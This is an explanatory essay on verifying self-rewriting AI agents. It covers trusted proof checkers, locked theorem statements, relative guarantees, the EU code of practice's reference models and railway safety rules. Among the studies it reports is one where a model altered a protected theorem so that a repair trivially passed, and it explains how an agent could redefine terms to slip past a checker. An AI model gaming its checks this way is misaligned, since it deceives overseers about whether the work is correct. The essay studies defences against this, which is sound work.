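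An agent can also stop improving because it no longer produces good rewrites. Cai and colleagues show with a small example that no evidence about the first rewrite can exclude this. An agent passes only the last of four tasks. Its first rewrite adds the first task, a gain of 25 points with no losses. The example then has two versions, which are identical up to this point:

| | Tasks passed at the start | After the first rewrite | After the second rewrite |
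|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 4 | 1 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Version B | 4 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4, and no later rewrite helps |

Every test of the first rewrite has the same result in both versions, so no rule based on those tests can determine whether the agent has reached a dead end. The Gödel machine's proof would have to account for the difference, because it compares entire futures.

### Protecting groups of tasks

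A limit on the average loss still allows the loss to be concentrated in one group. The five tasks that New loses could be all the tasks of one customer. Cai and colleagues show that if a group makes up a share w of the retained tasks, a limit of δ on the average change allows the group's own average to change by δ/w. With δ = 0.08, the average reward of a group with a tenth of the retained tasks could fall by 0.8.

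To protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of the retained tasks, the owner can set a stricter limit, requiring the average change over the tenth with the largest changes to be at most δ. In the example this tenth is seven tasks. New loses five of them, so the average is 5/7, or about 0.71, and New fails by a wide margin even though it improves overall. If the owner knows the tasks only from a sample, checking this limit can take about ten times as many sampled tasks as checking a limit on the overall average.

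## Proofs written by AI systems and the checks on them

A proof can cover every input, whereas a statistical test covers only the sampled tasks. But proofs have taken a lot of work to write, even for short routines like those in Amazon's cryptography library. AI systems can now write far longer proofs than those routines needed. A self-rewriting agent could therefore write both its successor and the proof used to justify accepting it, and the owner would need a way to rely on that proof without trusting the agent.

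### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

The usual solution is to let the agent propose anything and leave the decision to a small program that the agent cannot alter:

1. REWRITE outputs the text of New and a proof.
2. A fixed program, called the gate here, forms the statement that the proof has to establish, for instance that New never pays more than Old.
3. The trusted checker goes through the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier steps or permitted axioms.
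4. If the checker accepts, the gate installs exactly the text it received. Otherwise Old stays in service, and the agent may try again.

A proof can be checked the same way whether the agent found it by insight or by blind search. The idea goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1997. In Necula's scheme, a program comes with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

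*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to single actions. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip, and every booking needs a proof that total spending stays within 2,000 euros. A program called the Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the proof and makes the booking only if the proof is valid. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the agent, so it still holds if the agent is rewritten. It does depend on the Airlock's software and on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, and it doesn't ensure that the agent books anything.

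### What has to stay fixed

The gate protects the owner only if the agent cannot change any of these:

- the checker and the gate around it
- the statement to be proved, including the definitions it uses
- the permitted axioms
- the link between the code in the proof and the code that runs

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the checker fixed while nearly everything else changed. Their agents write proofs for the proof checker Lean and may rewrite their own prompts, tools and proof strategies. A fixed program rechecks every proof, whatever the agents report. It runs their code on a copy of the files and reverts or rejects any change to its own files. Over 15 generations, the share of 244 held-out problems that the agents solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, so they could improve substantially under a fixed checker.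 But the program checked only the agents' mathematics. A new version had to pass basic tests showing that its code ran, but there was no proof that it was as good as its predecessor, and the solve rate did not rise steadily.

An agent that cannot change the proof checker may still change the theorem it was asked to prove. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol try to repair twelve failed proofs for Isabelle, another proof checker. They ran each of five workflows three times on each proof, for a total of 180 runs. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 runs, but in six of these the model had changed text outside the part it was allowed to edit. In one case it added the desired conclusion to the theorem's assumptions, which made the proof trivial. Isabelle correctly accepted this because the proof of the changed theorem was valid. A second checker, which compares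 the protected text byte by byte with the original, caught all six.

The six violations came from two workflows in which the model could edit the whole file over several attempts. Isabelle accepted 69 results from these workflows. When the model could return only the body of the proof, it committed no violations and repaired the proof in 29 of 36 runs, compared with 31 in the comparable workflow with full access. Locking the statement therefore led to only slightly fewer repairs, at least on these twelve proofs, which came from the researchers' own projects. The second checker has not been proved correct, so its users have to trust it.

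A theorem can also change its meaning while its text stays the same. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, give the example of a function that moves a number x into the interval from lo to hi:

```
before:  clamp(lo, hi, x) = max(lo, min(hi, x))
after:   clamp(lo, hi, x) = min(hi, max(lo, x))
```

The two versions agree unless lo is greater than hi. For clamp(5, 0, 7), the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. Every proof in the example file still works after the change. Similarly, if the owner's theorem is that New never pays more than allowance(r), an agent that can edit the definition of allowance can raise the limit to a million without changing the theorem.

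ProofPatch therefore lets a reviewer lock definitions as well as statements. Instead of the source text, it compares the expanded forms that Lean checks, and asks for a new review when any definition behind a statement changes. The researchers tried this on 229 pairs of revisions of Lean's mathematics library, with 12,898 simulated reviews. Changes affected 118 of the reviewed theorems, and comparing only the theorems' text would have missed 78 of those 118.

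They also ran an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-122B 344 times. In 144 runs it had to supply a missing proof, and in the other 200 it had to prove a locked theorem that the researchers had altered, usually making it false. The gate never accepted a changed locked statement or an unfinished proof. This is limited evidence, because the agent usually gave up or returned code that did not compile, so the gate had only 13 files with either fault to refuse. A better reason for confidence is that the gate accepts a file only if each locked statement has the same digital fingerprint as the original or Lean's core confirms that the two are equivalent.

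Locking a theorem statement does not correct it if it is wrong. Che and colleagues cite a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level theorems into Lean. Lean could process 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% had the intended meaning. ProofPatch's automatic warnings found at most 8% of the faulty statements in another collection. A person therefore still has to read any statement that an AI system drafts.

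The set of allowed axioms must be fixed, because an agent that could add 0 = 1 as an axiom could prove anything. Lean treats its placeholder for missing proofs as an axiom, so the check must reject that too. Che and colleagues allow only Lean's three standard axioms by default. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had to allow more in proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, because Lean's core could not handle some computations on long lists of bytes. The proofs run these computations outside the core and accept the results as axioms, so anyone who relies on the proofs must also trust Lean's compiler.

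The last item on the list matters because a proof about source code doesn't rule out compiler errors. Two of the Ethereum programs ran into a known compiler bug that could leave old data in storage even though the source code had replaced it. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou avoid this problem by proving theorems about bytecode, the instructions that the Ethereum machine executes. They still need an accurate model of that machine. Their model returned nothing when a program read 264 or more bytes of memory at once, which blocked two proofs until they fixed it. A different error in the model could have let an agent prove something false about the real machine. The owner also has to know that the machine is running the code the proof covers. Ciliberto and colleagues use remote attestation for this, in which a computer gives outsiders evidence of which software it is running.

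### Why a sound check refuses some good rewrites

Suppose that requests can be any whole number and that Old always finishes and never pays more than 50. Take any program c that needs no input, and consider this successor:

```
run c for at most r steps
if c has finished  then p := 1000000
                   else p := what Old pays
```

The successor always finishes, and it respects the spending limit if and only if c never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine whether each program finishes, for all programs. So no algorithm can determine whether each successor respects the limit, for all successors. Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none has. It does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

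Asking the agent for a proof helps only partly. Suppose that every good successor of this form had a proof from the permitted axioms, and that the axioms prove only true statements. For any c, we could then run c while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either c would finish, or we would find a proof that the successor respects the limit, which would mean that c never finishes. We could therefore always tell whether c finishes, which Turing proved impossible. So some good successors have no such proof, and a sound gate refuses them however capable the agent is. It also refuses any good successor whose proof the agent fails to find.

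The owner has some control over which good successors the gate refuses. For example, the gate could require every successor to calculate an amount q in any way it likes, subject to a time limit, and then end with

```
p := min(q, what Old pays)
```

If the program has no other way to pay, it respects the limit, and the gate only has to check its structure. The program could even use a new language model to calculate q. This gate would reject many good programs written differently, but an agent could often rewrite them in the required form.

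### A claim that self-modifying systems are unverifiable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much stronger conclusion, that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument uses a rule Φ that turns each program x into a successor Φ(x), and makes four assumptions:

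- Φ is computable and gives every program a successor.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- A program that never produces a result is unsafe, and so is its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

**Theorem.** No algorithm can decide, for every program x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe.

By the second assumption, the answer depends only on what x computes. It is yes for a program that never produces a result and no for the safe program in the last assumption. Rice's theorem therefore applies.

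The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita infers from it that no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. That doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives a result for every input, and Φ removes the results for all inputs except 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm can answer no for every program known to be safe. The only difficulty is determining whether the predecessor was safe, which the owner is assumed to know already.

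The inference holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it always finishes and never pays more than 50. On each request r, let Φ(x) pay what x pays, unless x pays exactly 13 on some request up to r, in which case Φ(x) pays a million. Then the successor of a safe program is safe exactly when the program never pays 13, and no algorithm can decide for every safe program whether it ever pays 13.

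The argument depends on unrestricted rewriting, because its last assumption requires Φ to turn some safe program into an unsafe one. A sound gate that demands a proof of safety prevents this, since a safe Old can be replaced only by a program with such a proof. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only a small, fixed set of changes. But the set of allowed changes need not be small, because the gate can accept any successor that comes with a proof.

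Gumbau Mezquita objects that such repeated checks have no general guarantee of correctness. A sound checker does guarantee that the programs it accepts are correct, although it may not accept every good program. This guarantee doesn't require the system to stop changing. Suppose that, when asked for an amount r, version k (k = 1, 2, 3, ...) pays 0 if r equals k and otherwise pays the smaller of r and 50. No two versions behave alike, but one short proof shows that none of them pays more than 50.

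The paper also argues that any supervisor able to check a general AI system must itself be a general, self-modifying system, and so needs a supervisor of its own. This may be true of a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the successor will do. A proof checker has an easier task because the agent supplies the proof, and the checker never needs to modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita is more convincing about tests, since for any test that examines only finitely many inputs, some program will pass it and fail on every other input.

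### Agent-written proofs for Ethereum contracts

A smart contract is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that can hold and transfer money. Nobody can change its bytecode after it is deployed, so one proof remains valid for the contract's lifetime. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou had AI agents prove that the bytecode of such contracts refines a more readable specification. The proofs cover every run except those that run out of gas, the budget for computation. They don't cover the contract's event log, so a contract that stopped recording its payments there could still pass.

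They report details for nine contracts with 8,229 lines of source code. For the seven whose specifications they timed, an agent needed one to five hours to draft the specification and compare it with the bytecode on random inputs. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote the proof:

| Contract | Source lines | Proof lines | Human prompts | New input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Time |
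|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (wallet) | 657 | 58,986 | 2 | 7.9 | 1.4 | 18h 14m |
| EAS (registry) | 715 | 79,681 | 2 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 22h 10m |
| Attester (example for EAS) | 112 | 19,879 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6h 09m |
| Morpho Blue (lending) | 503 | 84,090 | 1 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 14h 11m |
| Comet (lending) | 891 | 155,651 | 6 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 25h 40m |
| Uniswap v3 pool (exchange) | 1,611 | 162,053 | 1 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 30h 17m |
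| Uniswap v4 pool manager | 2,038 | 145,336 | 1 | 14.7 | 3.4 | 27h 09m |
| LlamaLend vault | 397 | 38,126 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 9h 16m |
| MetaMorpho vault | 1,305 | 199,933 | 5 | 19.7 | 3.7 | 34h 30m |

The agents completed all nine proofs, four of them from the initial prompt alone. The proofs total about 115 lines for each line of source code, although scripts generated more than half of those lines. The agents worked for about 188 hours, and Lean checks the results in less than three. The researchers finished within one month using two subscriptions at $200 a month each, but the subscriptions have a flat rate, so their price does not show what the computation cost. The table leaves out about 3.8 billion tokens of stored input that the agents reread.

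Some of the later prompts approved changes to the theorem. After 21 hours on Comet, the agent reported that with more gas than any block can supply, the contract could fail where the specification succeeds. The researchers then limited the theorem to smaller amounts of gas. Four of the nine theorems have side conditions. These conditions look reasonable, but in a self-rewrite the agent should not be able to add one without the owner's approval.

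### Carrying a proof to the next version

Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou also measured what it takes to keep a proof up to date. They took the Safe contract back to an earlier version and then forward through three changes to its source code. Separately, they recompiled it with different settings. Each time, an agent had to adapt the existing proof.

| Change to Safe | Source lines added / removed | Specification lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Human prompts | Time |
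|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to an earlier version | 11 / 58 | 5 / 38 | 3,216 / 3,917 | 1 | 1h 41m |
| First change forward | 24 / 10 | 4 / 3 | 2,468 / 2,445 | 1 | 44m |
| Second change forward | 28 / 0 | 22 / 0 | 2,821 / 2,020 | 1 | 39m |
| Third change forward | 6 / 1 | 4 / 2 | 1,781 / 1,431 | 1 | 1h 23m |
| Stronger optimisation | none | none | 2,380 / 2,221 | 1 | 28m |
| Different compilation method | none | 6 / 3 | 11,437 / 7,501 | 14 | 11h 03m |

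Updating the proof after each source change took less than two hours, compared with 18 for the original proof. Most of the changed proof lines only updated positions in the bytecode. The change in the last row took the most work even though the source code stayed the same, because the new compilation method rearranged the bytecode so much that the agent had to write a largely new proof. The amount of work depends on how much of the code under proof has changed, as it does when a relational proof pairs the steps of two programs.

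However, each of these theorems compares one version of Safe with its own specification, not with another version. Every source change came with a change to the specification. A worse successor could also pass if the agent edited the specification to match. A promise about the successor would need either a locked specification or a direct comparison with the predecessor.

Only the stronger optimisation left the specification unchanged, so the bytecode before and after it refines the same specification. That doesn't mean either version refines the other. For example, Frugal and Steady both refine Old, but on large unstopped requests Frugal always pays 0 and Steady always pays 50. Two versions have to agree only where their specification allows a single result, and the bytecode's specification leaves open how much gas the contract passes to other contracts.

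The short repair times suggest that an agent could also quickly prove a direct comparison between two similar versions, but none of these studies tried it. They also don't prove any relation between two versions of a language model. The models write the proofs, and the theorems are about mathematics or programs with exact specifications, the largest of which fits into 24 kilobytes. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and nobody has an exact specification of the answers it should give. An agent built around one could use these methods only for the surrounding code, such as the part that limits the agent's payments.

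## Relative guarantees compared with absolute specifications

Each of the nine Ethereum contracts had a specification that people could read and correct. An agent that answers customers or writes software rarely has one. Its owner may give up on saying what New should do and require only that it be no worse than Old. The argument for this choice has four premises:

1. Nobody has a complete specification of the system.
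2. The predecessor is acceptable.
3. If New stands in the chosen relation to an acceptable predecessor, New is acceptable too.
4. The relation is easier to check than a specification would be.

An owner with a complete specification would not need to compare the new program with the old one. The comparison is worthless if the old program was unacceptable or if the relation does not preserve what made it acceptable, and it saves no work if proving the relation is as hard as an absolute proof.

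### What people can write down

Even short programs can need long specifications. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) discusses a small C procedure that copies text from one memory buffer to another. To prove that it stays inside the buffers, a programmer has to record how large each buffer is, state how the sizes relate to the procedure's inputs, require that the buffers not overlap, and find an invariant for the loop. None of this shows that the copy is correct. For a system built around a language model, a complete specification would have to define a good answer to every possible message, and nobody knows how to write such a specification.

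An incomplete specification can still be useful. "Pay nothing when the stop flag is set" fits on one line and applies to every later version. It does not mention Old, which is an advantage because Old violates the rule on ten inputs and a refinement of Old would have to violate it too. Where people can write such a rule, it seems better than a relative guarantee.

However, rules like this mostly forbid things, and a successor that always pays 0 obeys them all. The owner can rule this out by adding minimum payments, but each new rule covers only what its writer thought of. If the agent does more than pay, even a stop rule requires decisions in advance. For example, if a travel-booking agent is told to stop after booking a family's flights but before booking their hotel, someone must already have decided whether stopping includes cancelling the flights. The argument for comparisons therefore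 holds for the behaviour that no rule covers, which for most agents is the larger part.

A comparison can also use a term that nobody has defined. Before each memory access, Lahiri and colleagues insert an assertion that the location is "valid", without saying which locations are valid. Checking one version alone would produce a warning at every access. To compare two versions, the tool has to prove that if Old accesses only valid locations on some input, so does New, whatever "valid" means. Since "valid" could mean "accessed by Old", the proof shows that New accesses only locations that Old accesses on that input. Similarly, an owner could forbid New to contact any company that Old would not have contacted, without listing the companies.

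### Whether the old version was good enough

Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues (2014), in *Verification Modulo Versions*, explain that programmers trust old code more than new code because they have tested, reviewed, deployed and reused it. Programmers sometimes leave a known bug alone to avoid compatibility problems. An agent that has handled payments for a year has a similar record, which is evidence about situations that no specification covers.

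A good record may depend on circumstances that end with the rewrite, though. Suppose a clerk reviewed each of Old's payments and rejected 2%. Customers saw only the other 98%, so the record reflects Old and the clerk together. If New works alone, a promise to be no worse than Old allows the bad 2% to go through. The owner can avoid this by requiring New to do at least as well as Old and the clerk did together, but checking that requires the clerk's decisions on the same requests.

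A predecessor that was harmless because it was weak is harder to deal with. Perhaps Old never exploited a security hole in a shop's website because it could not find one. New may have the same tendencies and more skill, yet behave like Old on the tasks Old used to handle. The owner could choose to accept the comparison as evidence only if New is no more capable than Old in the respects that matter.

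### Reference models in the EU's code of practice

The European Union follows roughly this approach in its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign up to this chapter fully assess such a model's risks before placing it on the market. They can skip parts of the assessment if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

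The conditions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. A model can serve as the reference for a given risk, such as help with biological weapons, if

- it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has the report, or it was on the market before the chapter came out,
- the company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and
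- there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about,
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, both of general capabilities and of those relevant to the risk, and
- no known difference between the models could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

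The company may ignore negligible differences in scores and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it does not know about the reference.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may also not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and its report on the model. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* imagines a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two models similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them.

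The benchmark condition requires that scores not rise, unlike a promise to perform at least as well as the predecessor. It therefore addresses the case of a predecessor that was safe because it was weak, but it also makes the provision of little use to a system that rewrites itself to become more capable. A cheaper or repaired successor might qualify, but a markedly better one would need the full assessment. This seems right, since Old's record contains no evidence about abilities Old lacked.

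Accepting models that were on the market before the chapter came out is more doubtful. Such a model may never have gone through the full assessment, so the case for it rests on the company's knowledge of it and the absence of known problems. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

The code also seems to prevent drift, in which many small increases in risk add up through a chain of comparisons. A model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it, so it apparently cannot become the reference for the next model. The reference therefore works like an anchor version.

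### When inputs and surroundings change

A successor that is more correct than Old is at least as reliable under every distribution of inputs. But the theorem compares the two versions under the same distribution, and the distribution may change when New takes over. Suppose that last year 1 request in 1,000 was a stopped request above 90, with all ten amounts equally common. Old failed on all of these, so its failure rate was 0.1%. This year they make up 1 request in 50. The successor Half repairs the defect only for requests from 91 to 95, so it fails on 1% of this year's requests. Half is strictly more correct than Old, but its failure rate this year is ten times Old's rate last year.

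The old version would have failed on 2% of this year's requests, so replacing it was the right decision. Comparing the two versions helps the owner choose between them, but an owner who could also switch the agent off needs an absolute limit on failures.

Railway engineers have long used both kinds of rule. The relative rule, GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The absolute rule, minimum endogenous mortality, limits how much risk a technical system may add, using the lowest death rate of any age group as the reference. According to Global Railway Review, this limit applies to the risk for an individual.

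The two rules can disagree, as an example with invented numbers shows. An old train line causes one death per 100 million journeys, and a new line has the same risk per journey. A commuter who made 500 journeys a year on the old line faced an annual risk of 5 in a million. The new line is so convenient that she now makes 1,500, which raises her risk to 15 in a million. The new line is as good as the old one per journey, but it breaks an absolute limit of 10 in a million on each person's annual risk. If her risk on the old line had been only 1 in a million, the same limit would have allowed a new line ten times as dangerous. People may also hand more work to a better agent, so total harm could rise even though each task is safer.

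The word "globally" permits trade-offs, such as safer trains in return for more dangerous level crossings. But a railway safety text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, aims to ensure that current safety performance does not fall in any member state, so an improvement in one country cannot make up for a decline in another. The first common safety targets were to be based on a study of the countries' existing targets and performance. This turns a comparison with the past into fixed numbers, much as an anchor version does.

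Someone also has to choose the absolute limits. Many railways use a risk matrix, a table that classifies each hazard by its probability and severity. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) considers it a weakness that users of the matrix choose the values on its margins themselves. An existing system at least has a level of risk that people have lived with. The EU does set upper limits on failure rates for some purely technical faults with critical or catastrophic consequences, but such faults are easier to count than most of the ways an AI agent can go wrong.

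An agent's powers can change as well as its inputs. Pu and colleagues report, based on a survey, that something harmless can become a safety risk when it lasts longer, carries more authority or applies more widely. For example, "do not ask for confirmation" may be sensible during one task but dangerous as a standing instruction. If the owner gives New access to more accounts in the same week as the rewrite, a comparison of the two programs under the old permissions does not cover the combined change. The owner can compare them again under the new permissions, but Old's good record under the old ones then gives much less assurance.

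### How much work a comparison saves

Lahiri and colleagues claim that relative correctness is often much cheaper to prove than absolute correctness if the two programs are similar. Their method starts from assertions in the code, such as "this pointer is not null". Each version gets a flag, ok, which starts as true and becomes false if an assertion fails. The tool then tries to prove

Old | New : equal starting states ≈> ok implies ok′

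by building a product program and guessing simple relations between matching variables, such as i = i′ or i′ ≤ i. As with the capped fees, such relations can be enough without a full description of either loop. The claim has the all-pairs form, so a program with open choices can fail against its own copy. To avoid that, the researchers make both versions read their open choices from the same input. Their method does not check whether New finishes.

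The researchers tried this on seven repairs of small programs, five of them based on real buffer overflows in open-source software. The tool proved that the repaired version accessed no new memory locations. In six cases it found all the necessary relations itself, and in the seventh the researchers had to specify that a loop counter never decreases.

Such a proof does not rule out errors that both versions share, as the text-copying procedure shows. The old version reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, and the new version checks first. The tool proves that the new version accesses only memory that the old one also accesses. But both versions finish by writing a 0 to mark the end of the text, even when the destination has no room for it. The new version can therefore still write outside the buffer, and the proof holds because the old version does the same.

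Logozzo and colleagues analyse the two versions separately. They infer from Old the conditions its environment must meet for it to succeed, then assume those conditions when they check New. Suppose Old calls an external function, balance(), and divides by the result. The checker has no information about balance(), so it warns that the result could be 0. But Old can succeed only if the result is not 0. The tool records this condition and assumes it after New's calls to balance(), which removes the warning. If New also takes the square root of the result, a warning remains, because Old can succeed with a negative result. A proof obtained this way shows that New is correct wherever these conditions hold.

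Many commercial tools hide a warning if it resembles one from the previous version. This is less reliable because, if a tool matches warnings by line number and someone inserts a faulty assertion where an old one used to be, the tool may hide the new fault and report the old one again.

In both studies, the comparisons left far fewer warnings for people to examine. A warning is a possible failure that the tool cannot rule out, and many are false alarms.

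| Code | What the figures count | New version checked alone | With the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 altered versions of seven C programs (Lahiri and colleagues) | versions with warnings | 110 | 50 |
| Seven sample Windows drivers, Vista to Windows 7 (Lahiri and colleagues) | procedures with warnings | 16 | 6 |
| Three projects of ActorFx, about three months apart (Logozzo and colleagues) | warnings | 826 | 226 |
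| A large Microsoft code base, three weeks apart: changed methods (Logozzo and colleagues) | warnings | 1,126 | 558 |
| The same code base: new methods (Logozzo and colleagues) | warnings | 1,090 | 1,090 |

In ActorFx, an open-source framework, the comparison removed 72.6% of the warnings. The researchers removed the rest by adding 153 annotations over a couple of hours, and found some bugs while doing so.

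These figures measure the reviewer's workload, not the effort a proof takes, and some of the warnings that the comparison omits may concern real faults that Old already had. For the first two rows, the tool followed each loop for only two passes, so the absence of a warning proves nothing about runs with more passes. Comparing can also add warnings. One driver produced no warnings when the tool checked the new version alone but produced one in the comparison, because the analysis allowed for the possibility that a subroutine might succeed on the old version's input and fail on the new version's.

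The last row of the table is the most relevant to self-rewriting agents. The tool matches methods by name and parameters, so it has no conditions to carry over to a method that is new or has a new name. The comparison removed 568 of the 2,216 warnings in changed and new methods, or about 26%. One project, VFS, grew from 20 methods to 48 in the three weeks. The tool treated 47 of them as new, and all 84 of the project's warnings remained. Fedyukovich, Sery and Sharygina similarly report that their checker for updated C programs can be drastically faster than checking from scratch if the change has little impact.

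The saving mostly disappears in a large rewrite, unless the agent divides the rewrite into small steps or keeps Old's code as a limit on New's payments. Such a limit also prevents any improvement that would exceed it.

Statistical tests follow the same pattern. To measure a success rate of about 90% with a standard error of 1 point, the owner needs 900 runs of New. Measuring the difference between New and Old with the same standard error takes 400 tasks, or 800 runs, if they disagree on only 4% of tasks. If New is so different that its failures are unrelated to Old's, they disagree on about 18% of tasks, and the owner needs 1,800 tasks, or 3,600 runs. All of these tests need a way to recognise a success, which already requires a partial specification.

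### Combining rules, a comparison and an anchor

The objections do not all count against the same kind of guarantee, so the owner can combine several. For the payment agent, a combined guarantee could look like this:

- Rules. Every run of New ends, with p′ ≤ r, and with p′ = 0 if stop is set.
- Comparison. On unstopped requests up to 100, each new run has an old match that paid at least as much and an old match that paid no more.
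- Anchor. On current unstopped requests, the share that receives a payment is at most 5 percentage points lower with New than with the first version.

The comparison omits stopped requests because no program could both match Old on the ten bad inputs and obey the stop rule. Where Old conflicts with a rule, the rule has to take priority. On requests above 100, which Old was not built for, only the rules apply.

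To see what each part adds, suppose Old is the first version, half of all unstopped requests are above 50, and Old pays 50 on nine out of ten of those. Then 95% of unstopped requests receive a payment, ignoring requests for 0. The table includes a new candidate, Idle, which is like Repaired but always pays 0 on unstopped requests above 50.

| Candidate | Rules | Comparison | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
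| Half: like Old, but pays 0 on stopped requests from 91 to 95 | fails | passes | passes |
| Zero: always pays 0 | passes | fails | fails |
| Idle | passes | passes | fails, with 50% |
| Repaired: like Old, but always pays 0 when stop is set | passes | passes | passes |

Idle passes the comparison because Old could have paid 0 on any large request, although it seldom did. Detecting the loss requires measuring how often customers receive something.

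Rejecting Half means giving up an improvement on Old. An owner who wants to allow gradual repairs can require only relative correctness under each rule. Once one version satisfies a rule on every input, all later versions must do so too, and the requirement becomes absolute. For a stop signal, there is little reason to wait for that, because a few lines of code outside the agent can block all payments while the flag is set.

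The combination still relies on Old wherever no rule applies. If the clerk used to reject 2% of Old's payments for reasons nobody recorded, New may pass all three tests and still make those payments. The owner should therefore write a rule whenever someone has had to correct the agent for a reason they can state, and keep the clerk until such corrections become rare.

Someone may also discover a fault in the anchor. The EU's six-month period suggests that the owner should then either find another anchor or use other means to check each version that passed by relying on the old one. The owner can do this only with a record of which versions relied on which anchor, so the record must be kept where the agent cannot rewrite it.
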